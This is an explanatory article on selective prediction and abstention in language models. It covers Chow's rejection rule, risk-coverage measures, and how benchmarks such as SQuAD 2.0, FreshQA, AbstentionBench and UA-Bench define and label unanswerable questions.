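# Answerability and abstention in selective prediction benchmarks

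## Selective prediction: answering only some questions

Selective prediction is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that can decline to answer. Such a system produces an answer and a measure of confidence, and withholds the answer when the confidence is too low. The idea dates from the 1950s and suits any task in which a wrong output is worse than a missing one. For example, a scanner can pass a smudged character to a clerk, and a language model can respond "I don't know". Older papers call this rejection. In work on language models, the usual term is abstention, meaning a response that gives no definite answer to the question as posed.

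Researchers test these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. For most of the field's history, every benchmark question had a right answer. Newer benchmarks for language models also include questions that nobody should answer as posed, because they lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The field still takes most of its measures from the older theory, which did not consider such questions.

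### Coverage and selective risk

A selective predictor consists of a predictor f, which produces an answer for every input, and a selection function g, which accepts or rejects that answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the pair as (f, g). For an input x, the output is f(x) if g(x) = 1 and "don't know" if g(x) = 0. In most systems g only compares a confidence score with a threshold, so a developer can change the threshold to make the model answer more or fewer questions without retraining it.

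Two numbers describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that g accepts, or E[g(x)], where E stands for the average over all inputs. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs alone:

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here y is the correct label, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage and selective risk are hard to interpret separately, since a system that answers one easy question in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero.

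The table lists the ten questions of an invented quiz, sorted by the system's confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system answers that question and all those above it.

| Question | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.86 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
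| 5 | 0.80 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.72 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.61 | wrong | 70% | 28.6% |
| 8 | 0.55 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.25 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. A developer who accepts one error in five answers would set the threshold just below 0.72 and answer 60% of the questions, while one who accepts no errors could answer only 30%. The average of the last column, about 19%, approximates the area under the curve, a common summary measure for which lower is better. Ranking all six correct answers above the four wrong ones would lower it to about 11%, but not to zero, because f would still get four questions wrong. Withholding answers at random would leave the risk at 40% on average, whatever the coverage.

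So the curve reflects both how often f is right and how well the confidence score sorts right answers from wrong ones. These two abilities can't be distinguished from scores that ignore coverage. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures aren't enough to tell which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it kept only its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at matched coverage, adjusting the threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

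### Chow's rule

The classical method for setting the threshold comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read print. Chow treated the reading of worn or noisy characters as a problem in statistical decision theory in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957). Chow then described an optimal rejection rule and worked out how errors and rejections trade off against each other in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

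The derivation is short. Suppose that a wrong answer costs C_e, a rejection costs a smaller amount C_r, and a right answer costs nothing. For a given input, let p be the probability that the best available answer is right. Answering then costs (1 − p) · C_e on average, while rejecting costs C_r for certain. Rejection is cheaper when

(1 − p) · C_e > C_r, or equivalently 1 − p > C_r / C_e.

The system should reject when its chance of error exceeds the ratio of the rejection cost to the error cost, C_r / C_e, or equivalently when its confidence is below t = 1 − C_r / C_e. The choice on one input does not affect the cost of any other, so choosing the lower expected cost each time also minimises the expected total. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give the rule in this form for two classes, with t at least one half because the more likely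 class is right at least half the time. When the two expected costs are equal, either choice is optimal, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* for a version of the rule that allows any loss function.

If the confidences in the table are true probabilities, and the penalty is 4 for an error and 1 for a rejection, the threshold is 0.75 and the system answers the top five questions. Answering the sixth, at confidence 0.72, would add an average penalty of 0.28 × 4 = 1.12, slightly more than the 1 for rejecting it. The total penalty on this quiz is 9, for one error and five rejections, compared with 16 for answering everything and 10 for answering nothing. The sixth answer happened to be right, so including it would have reduced the total to 8. The rule minimises the average penalty over many such quizzes, but not necessarily the total on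 any one of them.

The threshold also determines how many right answers the system gives up to avoid each additional error. Raising it slightly above t withholds answers with probabilities close to t, of which a share 1 − t would have been wrong. At t = 0.75, the system gives up three right answers for each error it avoids, and at t = 0.95 it gives up nineteen. Reaching a very low error rate therefore means giving up many right answers per error avoided, even when the probabilities are exact.

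The penalty for rejecting an input can be hard to quantify, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that disengages and hands the car back to its driver. Instead of setting a penalty, developers can set a maximum risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three versions of the problem have solutions of the same form. The model accepts an input when its expected loss is below a threshold, rejects it when the loss is above the threshold, and, if necessary, chooses at random when the two are equal. Only the threshold and the probability of accepting at the threshold differ between versions.

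A more serious weakness is that Chow's rule assumes known probabilities, while real systems have to estimate them. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The risk-coverage curve is less sensitive to these errors because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Chow's rule also requires the scores to match how often the answers are right, which is called calibration.

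### From classifiers to question answering

Chow's analysis left open what a system can achieve when it has only a sample of examples to learn from. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied when such a system can guarantee zero errors on the inputs it accepts. They considered an idealised case in which one unknown rule from a set of candidates determines the label of every input. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training examples and answers only where all of these rules agree. The true rule is among them, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong. If the set of candidates is finite, the guaranteed upper bound on the share of inputs rejected shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, there is no general guarantee of any coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe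 a case with linear classifiers in which a learner must reject every input to guarantee zero errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv settled for a small error rate that holds with high probability, and applied the scheme to deep neural networks. Their method takes a trained image classifier and uses its highest output score as the confidence. It then searches through thresholds on a labelled sample. At each candidate threshold it counts the errors among the accepted images and computes an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing for the chance that the sample was a lucky one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while classifying almost 60% of the test images. (An error here means that the true class was missing from the network's top five guesses.)

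Selective prediction research on question answering introduced test questions unlike the training data. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are spans of text from Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and questions from another dataset. The model's probabilities were a poor guide to its accuracy on the unfamiliar half. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other dataset. By answering only when the probability was above a threshold, the system could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, smaller model to predict the first model's errors, using a few examples from a third dataset. This raised coverage to 56% at the same accuracy. A perfect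 selection function would have reached 75% with the same answers.

Some developers now train large language models to say when they do not know, instead of adding a separate selector. This merges f and g and largely fixes the coverage. Zhang and colleagues compared one such method, TruthRL, with a plain threshold on a strong confidence score, at matched coverage, over three models and three sets of factual questions. The original model would have answered wrongly about 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained and 85% of those on which the threshold did. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, but only because its training had improved the answers. On this evidence, a separate selector chooses which questions to leave unanswered about as well as a model trained to abstain.

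### A label for every input

Chow's assumption that every input has a correct answer survived all these changes. In his set-up, even a smudged letter was printed as a particular letter. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's definitions, every image x has a label y from a finite list. Kamath and colleagues chose six datasets whose questions they describe as all answerable. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026), which offers guaranteed error rates for language models, pairs each query with a reference answer and sorts the results into rejected, accepted and correct, and accepted and incorrect. Under this assumption, the only reason to reject an input is that f may predict the wrong label.

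The formulas do not cover questions without an answer, because the loss compares f(x) with y and there is no y. An evaluator can count any definite answer to such a question as an error, but the score then does not separate these errors from wrong answers to questions that have a right one. Suppose that question 4 in the table asked which king of France signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, when France was a republic, and that question 7 asked for the date of some other treaty and the system was a year out. The table records both as wrong. A larger model or a search engine could correct the answer to question 7, but neither could supply a king's name for question 4. The useful reply to question 4 is that France had no king.

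Kamath and colleagues distinguished predicting errors from detecting unanswerable questions, and tested whether a model's confidence could do the second. They used SQuAD 2.0, a later version of their training set in which some passages do not contain the answer to the question, and looked for the confidence threshold that best separated these questions from the rest. Their best score was 54.0%, only slightly above the 48.9% that comes from always giving the more common verdict. The test was hard because the model had trained only on answerable questions, but it is still fair evidence that a score built to predict errors does not necessarily detect missing answers.

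The supposedly answerable datasets also contained some questions that could not be answered from their passages. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 cases from one pairing of datasets in which their system had withheld an answer that the benchmark counted as right. In a quarter of these cases, the passage did not contain enough evidence to answer the question, so the system lost credit for abstaining when a careful reader would have done the same.

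*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sorts questions into three states: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, and unanswerable. The states are based on what the model would say if it had to reply, so a question keeps its state when the system abstains. An ideal system answers questions in the first state and abstains on the rest. Wagner criticizes the usual method, a threshold on one confidence score, for failing to distinguish wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to questions that should not be answered at all.

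Whether an answerable question falls in the first or second state depends on the model. Wagner tested five fairly small language models on answerable questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that contains both answerable and unanswerable questions, and between 58% and 72% of the questions fell in the second state. Whether a question belongs in the third state depends on the question and the evidence that counts, not on how good the model is. A benchmark meant to test abstention therefore has to establish whether each question has an answer and whether the model being tested is likely to give it.

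## What makes a question answerable

Whether a question is answerable can depend on the text supplied with it as well as on its wording. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some passages do not contain the answer, includes the question "Who discovered Y. pestis?" Alexandre Yersin identified the plague bacterium in 1894, but the passage mentions only the bacterium and not Yersin, so the benchmark treats the question as unanswerable. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives an abstention on such a question a score of 1 and any other response a score of 0, so a model that replies "Yersin" gets no credit.

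Whether a question is answerable depends on the evidence, the date and sometimes the answerer. As a working definition, a question is answerable if the evidence available on a given date leaves exactly one acceptable answer. The answerer matters when the evidence is what a particular model learned in training.

A question can fall short of this definition because the evidence supports no answer or because it supports several. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, gives an example with two competing answers. On the question of which team has won the most football World Cups, Brazil has the most wins according to the accompanying text, but Germany has officially claimed the title of most successful team. A model that has to rely on the text has two candidates, while one allowed to use its training data as well can settle on Brazil. The survey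 counts this kind of conflict as a reason to abstain.

Benchmark designers also have to decide which answers are acceptable, and their decisions are not always consistent. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets into one test of abstention. One of these, SituatedQA, has questions whose answers depend on a place or time that the asker leaves out. *AbstentionBench* kept the questions with a missing place as unanswerable but dropped those with a missing time, on the grounds that they have several answers rather than none. Under the working definition, both kinds lack a single answer. It also dropped questions about hypothetical history, such as what would have happened if the United States had lost its War of Independence, because a model might reasonably speculate instead of abstaining.

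### Evidence, date and answerer

A single passage is the narrowest body of evidence in common use. In SQuAD 2.0, an answer counts only if the paragraph entails it. Anyone can check such a label by reading one paragraph, but can learn little from it about whether the question has an answer elsewhere. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages, from two datasets that pair each question with a Wikipedia article. Some were simple factual questions whose answers were on the web but not in the paired article. Others had a false premise, or were so ill-defined that a reader could only guess what the asker wanted.

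Sometimes a question is unanswerable because the document omits information it should contain. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 questions that privacy policies left unanswered. Among the relevant questions, 32% were vague or ambiguous, and rewording might make these answerable. Of the questions that were both relevant and well-formed, 95.7% asked about something a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to cover.

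In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) objected that unanswerable questions tied to a passage could become answerable with more information. In their own benchmark, SelfAware, answerability depends on what people know. It contains 1,032 questions that three analysts all judged unanswerable, with search engines allowed. In a sample of 100 of these, 27% were completely subjective, 25% lacked a scientific consensus, 23% were philosophical, 15% asked about imagined futures, and 10% were mathematical problems with too many variables.

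The mathematical problems are open to the same objection. In one, John earns 6 dollars and 18 dollars and spends "3 or 5" dollars a week, and the question is how long the money will last. The answer is eight weeks at 3 dollars a week and just under five at 5 dollars, so one more fact about John's spending would settle it. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also uses human knowledge as the standard for its dataset, Known Unknown Questions. About a sixth of the dataset's unknown questions are ambiguous, such as "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?", which anyone with a scale could answer for a particular watermelon.

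What people know changes, so answerability labels based on it need a date. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) addressed this with FreshQA, 600 questions whose answers they committed to updating. One question is how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse. Its premise was false when they wrote it because he had no spouse, but would become true if he remarried. FreshQA gives credit only for a definite answer that is correct at the time of the test.

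For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues reused FreshQA but judged whether its questions were answerable from the models' training data. They compared the October and December 2024 editions, which fall on either side of the latest training cut-off among the models they tested. If an answer changed between the editions, they labelled the question unanswerable, because the training data could contain only the old answer. When Vu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on FreshQA, it refused to answer 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts and got no credit for these refusals. But in AbstentionBench, a refusal is the desired response to a question whose answer has changed since training.

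### The six scenarios in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues sort their unanswerable questions into six scenarios, which they say can overlap and are not exhaustive. They sort partly by whether more detail would make a question answerable. They say it would when the context is underspecified, but not when the answer is unknown. The table extends this test to the other four scenarios.

| Scenario | Example | Would added detail make it answerable? |
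|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | No, because nobody has the missing fact |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | No, because the question itself is mistaken |
| Stale | What is the current audience score of the newest season of *The Rings of Power*? | Yes, if the detail is up-to-date information |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor today? | Only if the asker supplies a criterion, such as the number of patents |
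| Underspecified context | A counsellor advises Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? | Yes, a fact about Betty or James |
| Underspecified intent | When did we last miss the NCAA tournament? | Yes, the team that "we" refers to |

AbstentionBench opens with a question from a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone, a steroid, per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog would get 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so without the weight the dose can only be given as a formula. Because the owner's intent is clear and only the weight is missing, this is a case of underspecified context.

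A vet who has just weighed the dog can answer the same question immediately, because the vet's evidence includes the weight. Knowing the breed would narrow the range of likely weights, which is enough only if the remaining error in the dose is acceptable. A model that assumed an average dog's weight would sometimes be right, but it could not work out this dog's weight from medical knowledge. A useful reply would give the formula and ask for the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues would count this as an abstention, since their definition includes partial answers.

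Stale questions differ from the other five scenarios because their label depends on the model. A later training run or a search engine can make them answerable without any change in the question or the world. When Vu and colleagues added search results to GPT-4's prompt, its accuracy on FreshQA rose by 49 percentage points under the stricter of their two scoring methods. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless applied one cut-off date, October 2024, to every model. If a model's training ended earlier, the benchmark still counts questions as answerable when their answers changed between the model's own cut-off and that date.

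The boundary is sometimes unclear in practice. Some "answer unknown" questions ask a text-only system to do things it can't, such as translate an audio file from Italian. A model that accepts audio could do this, so here too the right label depends on the model.

### Three kinds of missing answer

Kirichenko and colleagues define the unknown-answer scenario as questions without a documented, commonly agreed answer. Questions can lack such an answer for quite different reasons, but benchmarks often group them together.

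Some questions have no answer that anyone could discover. Orwell did not write *Tom Sawyer*, for example, so there is no year in which he wrote it. SelfAware includes the question of whether "you" would rather go into space or explore the deepest sea. People can answer this for themselves, but there is no general fact about which is preferable.

Other questions have answers that nobody can know. A definite number of birds were alive at noon on 1 January 1500, but nobody counted them and no surviving evidence would allow an exact count. A biologist could still estimate the number, so a good reply might contain a range.

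Other questions have answers that nobody knows yet. Amayuelas and colleagues separate questions about the future, such as which stock will perform best over ten years, from unsolved problems, such as whether one physical theory can explain everything. Philosophers dispute whether statements about the future are already true, but either way, nobody can check which stock did best until the ten years have passed. An unsolved problem has no known date for an answer. Someone may solve it tomorrow, and it could be the model being tested. An evaluator who counted every definite answer as an error would then mark a correct solution wrong.

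People in 2050 should easily be able to answer the question "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", so Wen and colleagues go too far in using it as an example of something no human or model could possibly know. The added-detail test in AbstentionBench has a similar problem. An announcement by the International Olympic Committee would settle which country hosts the 2050 games, so that question is unanswerable under the test only if "detail" means information that exists on the day of the test.

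The best reply also varies by question. A model should point out that Orwell did not write *Tom Sawyer*. It could estimate the number of birds and explain when the Olympic committee usually chooses a host. "I don't know" would be less useful in each case, even where it earns full credit as an abstention.

### False premises

Philosophers have disagreed for over a century about sentences that take something untrue for granted. Bertrand Russell (1905) argued in *On Denoting* that "The present king of France is bald" means that there is exactly one present king of France and that he is bald. Since there is no such king, the statement is false. P. F. Strawson (1950) replied in *On Referring* that a speaker who uses this sentence takes the king's existence for granted without asserting it, so if there is no king, the statement is neither true nor false. Philosophers now call such a background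 condition a presupposition.

On Russell's account, "no" is the correct answer to "Is the present king of France bald?", provided that it rejects the whole statement and does not mean that the king has hair. On Strawson's, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct.

Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel (1976) applied the idea of presupposition to questions in *The Logic of Questions and Answers*. A question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. The question "In what year did Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*?" has no true direct answer, because every direct answer has the form "Orwell wrote it in year n" and Mark Twain wrote the book. A respondent can still correct the question by denying its presupposition.

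A question with a false premise is unanswerable as posed, but there is an obviously correct reply, which is to correct the premise. Benchmarks classify that reply differently. In FreshQA, the correction is the right answer, and a model must point out the false premise to receive credit. For example, if a model is asked in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, the expected answer is that he did not play because of his vaccination status. AbstentionBench uses a second language model to classify replies, with instructions to count a correction as an abstention. A bare refusal such as "I can't answer that" also counts as an abstention, so it passes in AbstentionBench but fails in FreshQA.

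Wen and colleagues list refuting the query as one form of abstention, but they regard reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. It is unclear which of these applies to the reply "Orwell didn't write it, but Mark Twain published it in 1876."

A model's scores depend on whether correcting a false premise counts as an abstention or a right answer. Suppose a model answers 80 ordinary questions, 72 of them correctly, and corrects the false premises of 20 others. If the corrections count as abstentions, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 10%. If they count as right answers, the same replies give 100% coverage and 8% selective risk.

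Correcting a question's false premise counts as abstaining under the usual definition, but a benchmark that gives the same credit for "I don't know" does not test whether the model noticed the false premise. FreshQA does test this, because it gives credit only when the response points out the false premise.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Wen and colleagues organise the field by three reasons to abstain, which concern the query, the model's knowledge and human values. They score each from 0 to 1. For a query x and a possible response y, a(x) is the degree to which the query is answerable, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the response, and h is the agreement with human values of the query alone or together with the response. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, and the system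 may answer in part.

Their list of 31 benchmarks contains 11 about the query, five about the model's knowledge, 14 about human values and one that covers more than one perspective. The benchmarks on human values mostly test whether models refuse harmful requests. Such a request may have a definite answer, so whether a model should refuse it is a separate question from whether it is answerable. Kirichenko and colleagues left safety questions out of AbstentionBench for a similar reason.

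The line between problems with the query and limits of the model's knowledge is less settled. Wen and colleagues put a set of questions about the 2023 elections in the model knowledge category, because the models' training data was too old to contain the results. AbstentionBench would call the same questions stale and label them unanswerable.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, ask models to draw this line themselves. In their benchmark, UA-Bench, the model first reasons about the question and then gives one of three outputs:

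- **An answer**, if the question has a unique, objective answer that the model can confidently derive.
- **"Data Uncertain"**, if the question is ambiguous, underspecified or missing information that it needs for a unique answer.
- **"Model Uncertain"**, if the question is well defined but the answer is beyond the model's current abilities.

The three outputs correspond closely to Wagner's three states. Ren and colleagues want the model to report why it is abstaining because the next step depends on the reason. The model can ask the user for the missing detail when it reports data uncertainty, and can use a search engine or a calculator when it reports model uncertainty.

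They distinguish their two categories from an older pair in statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A standard formula separates them:

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and θ is the unknown process that produces the outcome y from the input x. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. The second is the epistemic part, how much learning θ would reveal about y.

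For example, suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Before the first toss, each coin has a one-half chance of heads and a total uncertainty of one bit. The fair coin's uncertainty is all aleatoric and remains after any number of tosses, while the other coin's is all epistemic and disappears after one toss.

The dog owner's question shows why aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty do not match the categories in UA-Bench. For a model that sees only the question, the uncertainty about the dose is aleatoric, because training on other dogs would not reveal this dog's weight. For the owner, it is epistemic, because the weight is fixed and a scale would reveal it. Under UA-Bench's definition, both cases are data uncertainty, since the question lacks a detail. Ambiguity fits the aleatoric and epistemic categories even less well. If a reader cannot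 tell which team "we" means, the doubt is about what the question means, not about a random outcome. Amayuelas and colleagues use a third term from earlier work for this, denotational uncertainty.

UA-Bench's categories do not fit unsolved problems well. "Are we alone in the universe?" is a fairly clear question with one correct answer that no current model can reach, so it seems to fit the definition of model uncertainty. But UA-Bench takes its unanswerable general-knowledge questions from SelfAware, which gives this one as an example of a question without scientific consensus. UA-Bench treats these questions as data uncertainty, though neither clarification from the user nor a search engine would settle this one.

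### Labels for questions and labels for models

Most benchmarks give each question one label that applies to every model. Ren and colleagues argue that this label identifies the kind of question, but not why a particular model cannot answer it. UA-Bench fixes its data-uncertain questions in advance, but counts a question as model-uncertain only if it has an answer that the model being tested fails to give.

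The main argument for labels relative to a model is that abstaining is meant to avoid errors, and models make different errors. An olympiad problem may be easy for one model and too hard for another, so only the weaker one should abstain. With fixed labels, the weaker model can score worse on one measure if it abstains and on another if it guesses wrongly. In Wen and colleagues' survey, one measure counts any abstention on an answerable question as unnecessary, even if the model would have answered wrongly, while abstention recall counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention.

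Fixed labels are practical because people can check them against the evidence without running a model, and every model faces the same test. Labels that depend on the model change the test from one model to the next. On UA-Bench's knowledge-intensive questions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 0.7% of the answerable ones, while Gemini 3 Flash answered 32.3%. "Model Uncertain" was therefore the expected output on about 99% of the answerable questions for Qwen3-1.7B and 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-1.7B could be right on almost all of them by always giving that output, even if it couldn't tell which ones it can answer.

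A single failure is weak evidence that an answer lies beyond a model's abilities. The model may have made an arithmetic error and might succeed on a second attempt. Repeated attempts would give a better estimate of how often it succeeds, and a benchmark could report that estimate alongside a fixed label for the question.

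## How benchmarks make and label unanswerable questions

Showing that a question is unanswerable is harder than showing that it is answerable, because the annotator has to check all the evidence instead of just finding an answer, and it is easy to overlook something in a long document. Designers also have to keep a question's wording or topic from giving the label away. If all the unanswerable questions in a benchmark were about philosophy, a system could abstain on that topic without checking whether the evidence contained an answer.

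### Questions written to look answerable

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph refers to a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the treaty's name, and a system that only matches keywords might answer with the act's name. Workers also saw existing SQuAD questions about each paragraph and could imitate their style.

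SQuAD 2.0 contains 53,775 unanswerable questions, which make up a third of its training set and about half of its test set. The rest are answerable questions from the first version, SQuAD 1.1. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored systems by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The best system scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, while human scores fell only from 91.2 to 89.5. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0.

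Unanswerable questions made by simple automatic methods were much easier to detect than those written by crowdworkers. In tests by Rajpurkar and colleagues, the best system scored 67.6 on the crowdworkers' questions in the development set. It scored 83.0 when questions were paired with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when a program swapped names, numbers and antonyms. The planted wrong answers worked as intended, accounting for about half of the wrong answers that both people and systems gave to unanswerable questions.

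To check the labels, Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that seven had answers. If 7% of all the unanswerable questions are mislabelled, a perfect reader would lose about 3.5 points on a test in which half the questions are unanswerable. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

Crowdworkers can also leave clues in their wording. In 9% of the sample, the worker added or removed a negation, as in "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" If "never" is more common in unanswerable questions, a system can learn to abstain whenever the word appears, without using the paragraph.

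### Real queries with no answer on the page

Some benchmarks start with questions that people asked because they wanted the answer. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses anonymized Google queries. An annotator saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name, or marked "null" if the page had none. The people who typed the queries were not trying to make them answerable or unanswerable, so they had no reason to leave the clues that a hired writer might.

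The *Natural Questions* training set has 307,373 questions with one annotator each, and the 7,830 development questions and 7,842 test questions have five annotators each. Under the standard scoring rule, a page counts as containing a long answer if at least two of the five annotators marked one.

People often miss answers on long pages, and the threshold of two allows for this. Suppose a page contains the answer but each annotator has only a one-half chance of finding it, independently of the others. A single annotator would wrongly mark the question null half the time. The chance that fewer than two of five annotators find the answer is (1 + 5)/32, or about 19%. Requiring three of the five to find it would raise the error rate back to 50%. Accepting an answer from any one annotator would lower it to about 3%, but then one careless annotator could cause an unanswerable question to be labeled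 answerable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 annotations for each of 302 questions to study how much annotators vary.

It is harder to agree on why a question has no answer. For *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi took 450 questions that all the *Natural Questions* annotators had marked null, searched the web for answers and sorted the questions by the reason for the null label. At first they agreed on only about 70% of the questions. After discussing 100 examples, they agreed on over 90% of new ones.

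A null label in *Natural Questions*, like an unanswerable label in SQuAD 2.0, applies only to the supplied text. Kirichenko and colleagues considered a modified version of *Natural Questions* for AbstentionBench but rejected it because many of the questions could be answered without the page.

### Deleted premises

Designers can also take a problem with a known answer and delete something that the solution needs. Kirichenko and colleagues did this automatically for three existing benchmarks:

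- **GSM8K-Abstain** uses school-level arithmetic word problems.
- **GPQA-Abstain** uses graduate-level science questions.
- **MMLU-Math-Abstain** uses school and college mathematics questions.

Their program looks for problems that give some context before the final question, then keeps the original and makes a copy without the context. AbstentionBench also includes UMWP, a set of math word problems that Sun and colleagues (2024) took from other datasets and altered to make them unanswerable. Fan and colleagues (2025) made similar sets by removing premises from problems in GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset.

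Deleting a number from a problem does not always make it unanswerable. For example, suppose a pen costs 3 dollars and a pencil costs 2 dollars. Ana buys 1 pen and some pencils for 7 dollars. How many pencils does she buy? The pencils cost 7 − 3 = 4 dollars, so she buys 2. The table shows what happens if one number is missing.

| Missing number | What the problem still implies | Number of pencils |
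|---|---|---|
| The total, 7 dollars | Ana spends 3 dollars on a pen and an unknown amount on pencils | Unknown |
| The price of a pencil, 2 dollars | The pencils cost 4 dollars together | Unknown, for example 2 or 4 |
| The price of a pen, 3 dollars | A pen and some 2-dollar pencils cost 7 dollars | Unknown, for example 2 or 3 |
| The number of pens, 1 | 3 × pens + 2 × pencils = 7 | Still 2 |

In the last row, the question can still be answered because Ana can only buy whole pens and pencils. With no pens she would need three and a half pencils, and with two pens she would need half a pencil, so she must have bought one pen and two pencils. If the total were 13 dollars, deleting the number of pens would make the question unanswerable, because she could have bought one pen and five pencils or three pens and two pencils.

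Deleting a number generally makes a problem unanswerable only if at least two values for that number fit the rest of the problem and lead to different answers. A solver may be able to recover the number from another sentence or from common knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. In a multiple-choice test, the options might rule out all but one value.

Kirichenko and colleagues deleted all the context, which here would leave only "How many pencils does she buy?" This is unanswerable, but easy to spot because the question is so short and "she" could be anyone. The program checks how a problem is laid out, not whether the context matters, so it can produce a wrong label if the final question makes sense alone. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a more careful method by Ouyang, who represents problems as trees and removes conditions that the answer depends on.

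To make training data for their work on UA-Bench, Ren and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite competition problems without a critical piece of information and GPT-4o mini judge whether each result still had a unique answer. If it did, they tried again up to five times before discarding the problem. They acknowledge that this leaves more labelling errors than human annotation would. For example, a checker that overlooked the need for whole pens and pencils would wrongly label the last problem in the table unanswerable.

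### Missing options and mismatched images

A benchmark designer can make a multiple-choice question unanswerable as posed by removing its correct option. Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and offers only Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The correct answer is Canberra, but a system that has to choose an option cannot give it. This method takes little work because the designer already knows which option to remove. It fails if one of the remaining options is also acceptable, or if the instructions ask for the best available option, since choosing the closest one would be reasonable.

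MM-UPD applies this method to questions about images. Some of its questions lack the correct option, some have options that do not fit the question, and some have an image that does not fit the question. Each unsolvable question has a solvable version. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli et al., 2026) used MM-UPD to test a way of making models abstain by changing their internal activity.

Hasanov and colleagues also made unanswerable visual questions to find patterns of internal model activity linked to abstention. They started with GQA, a set of questions about photographs with a list of the objects in each photograph. They made questions unanswerable by moving them to different photographs, asking about objects missing from the lists, adding false premises, or removing the correct option. Every question had an "Unanswerable" option.

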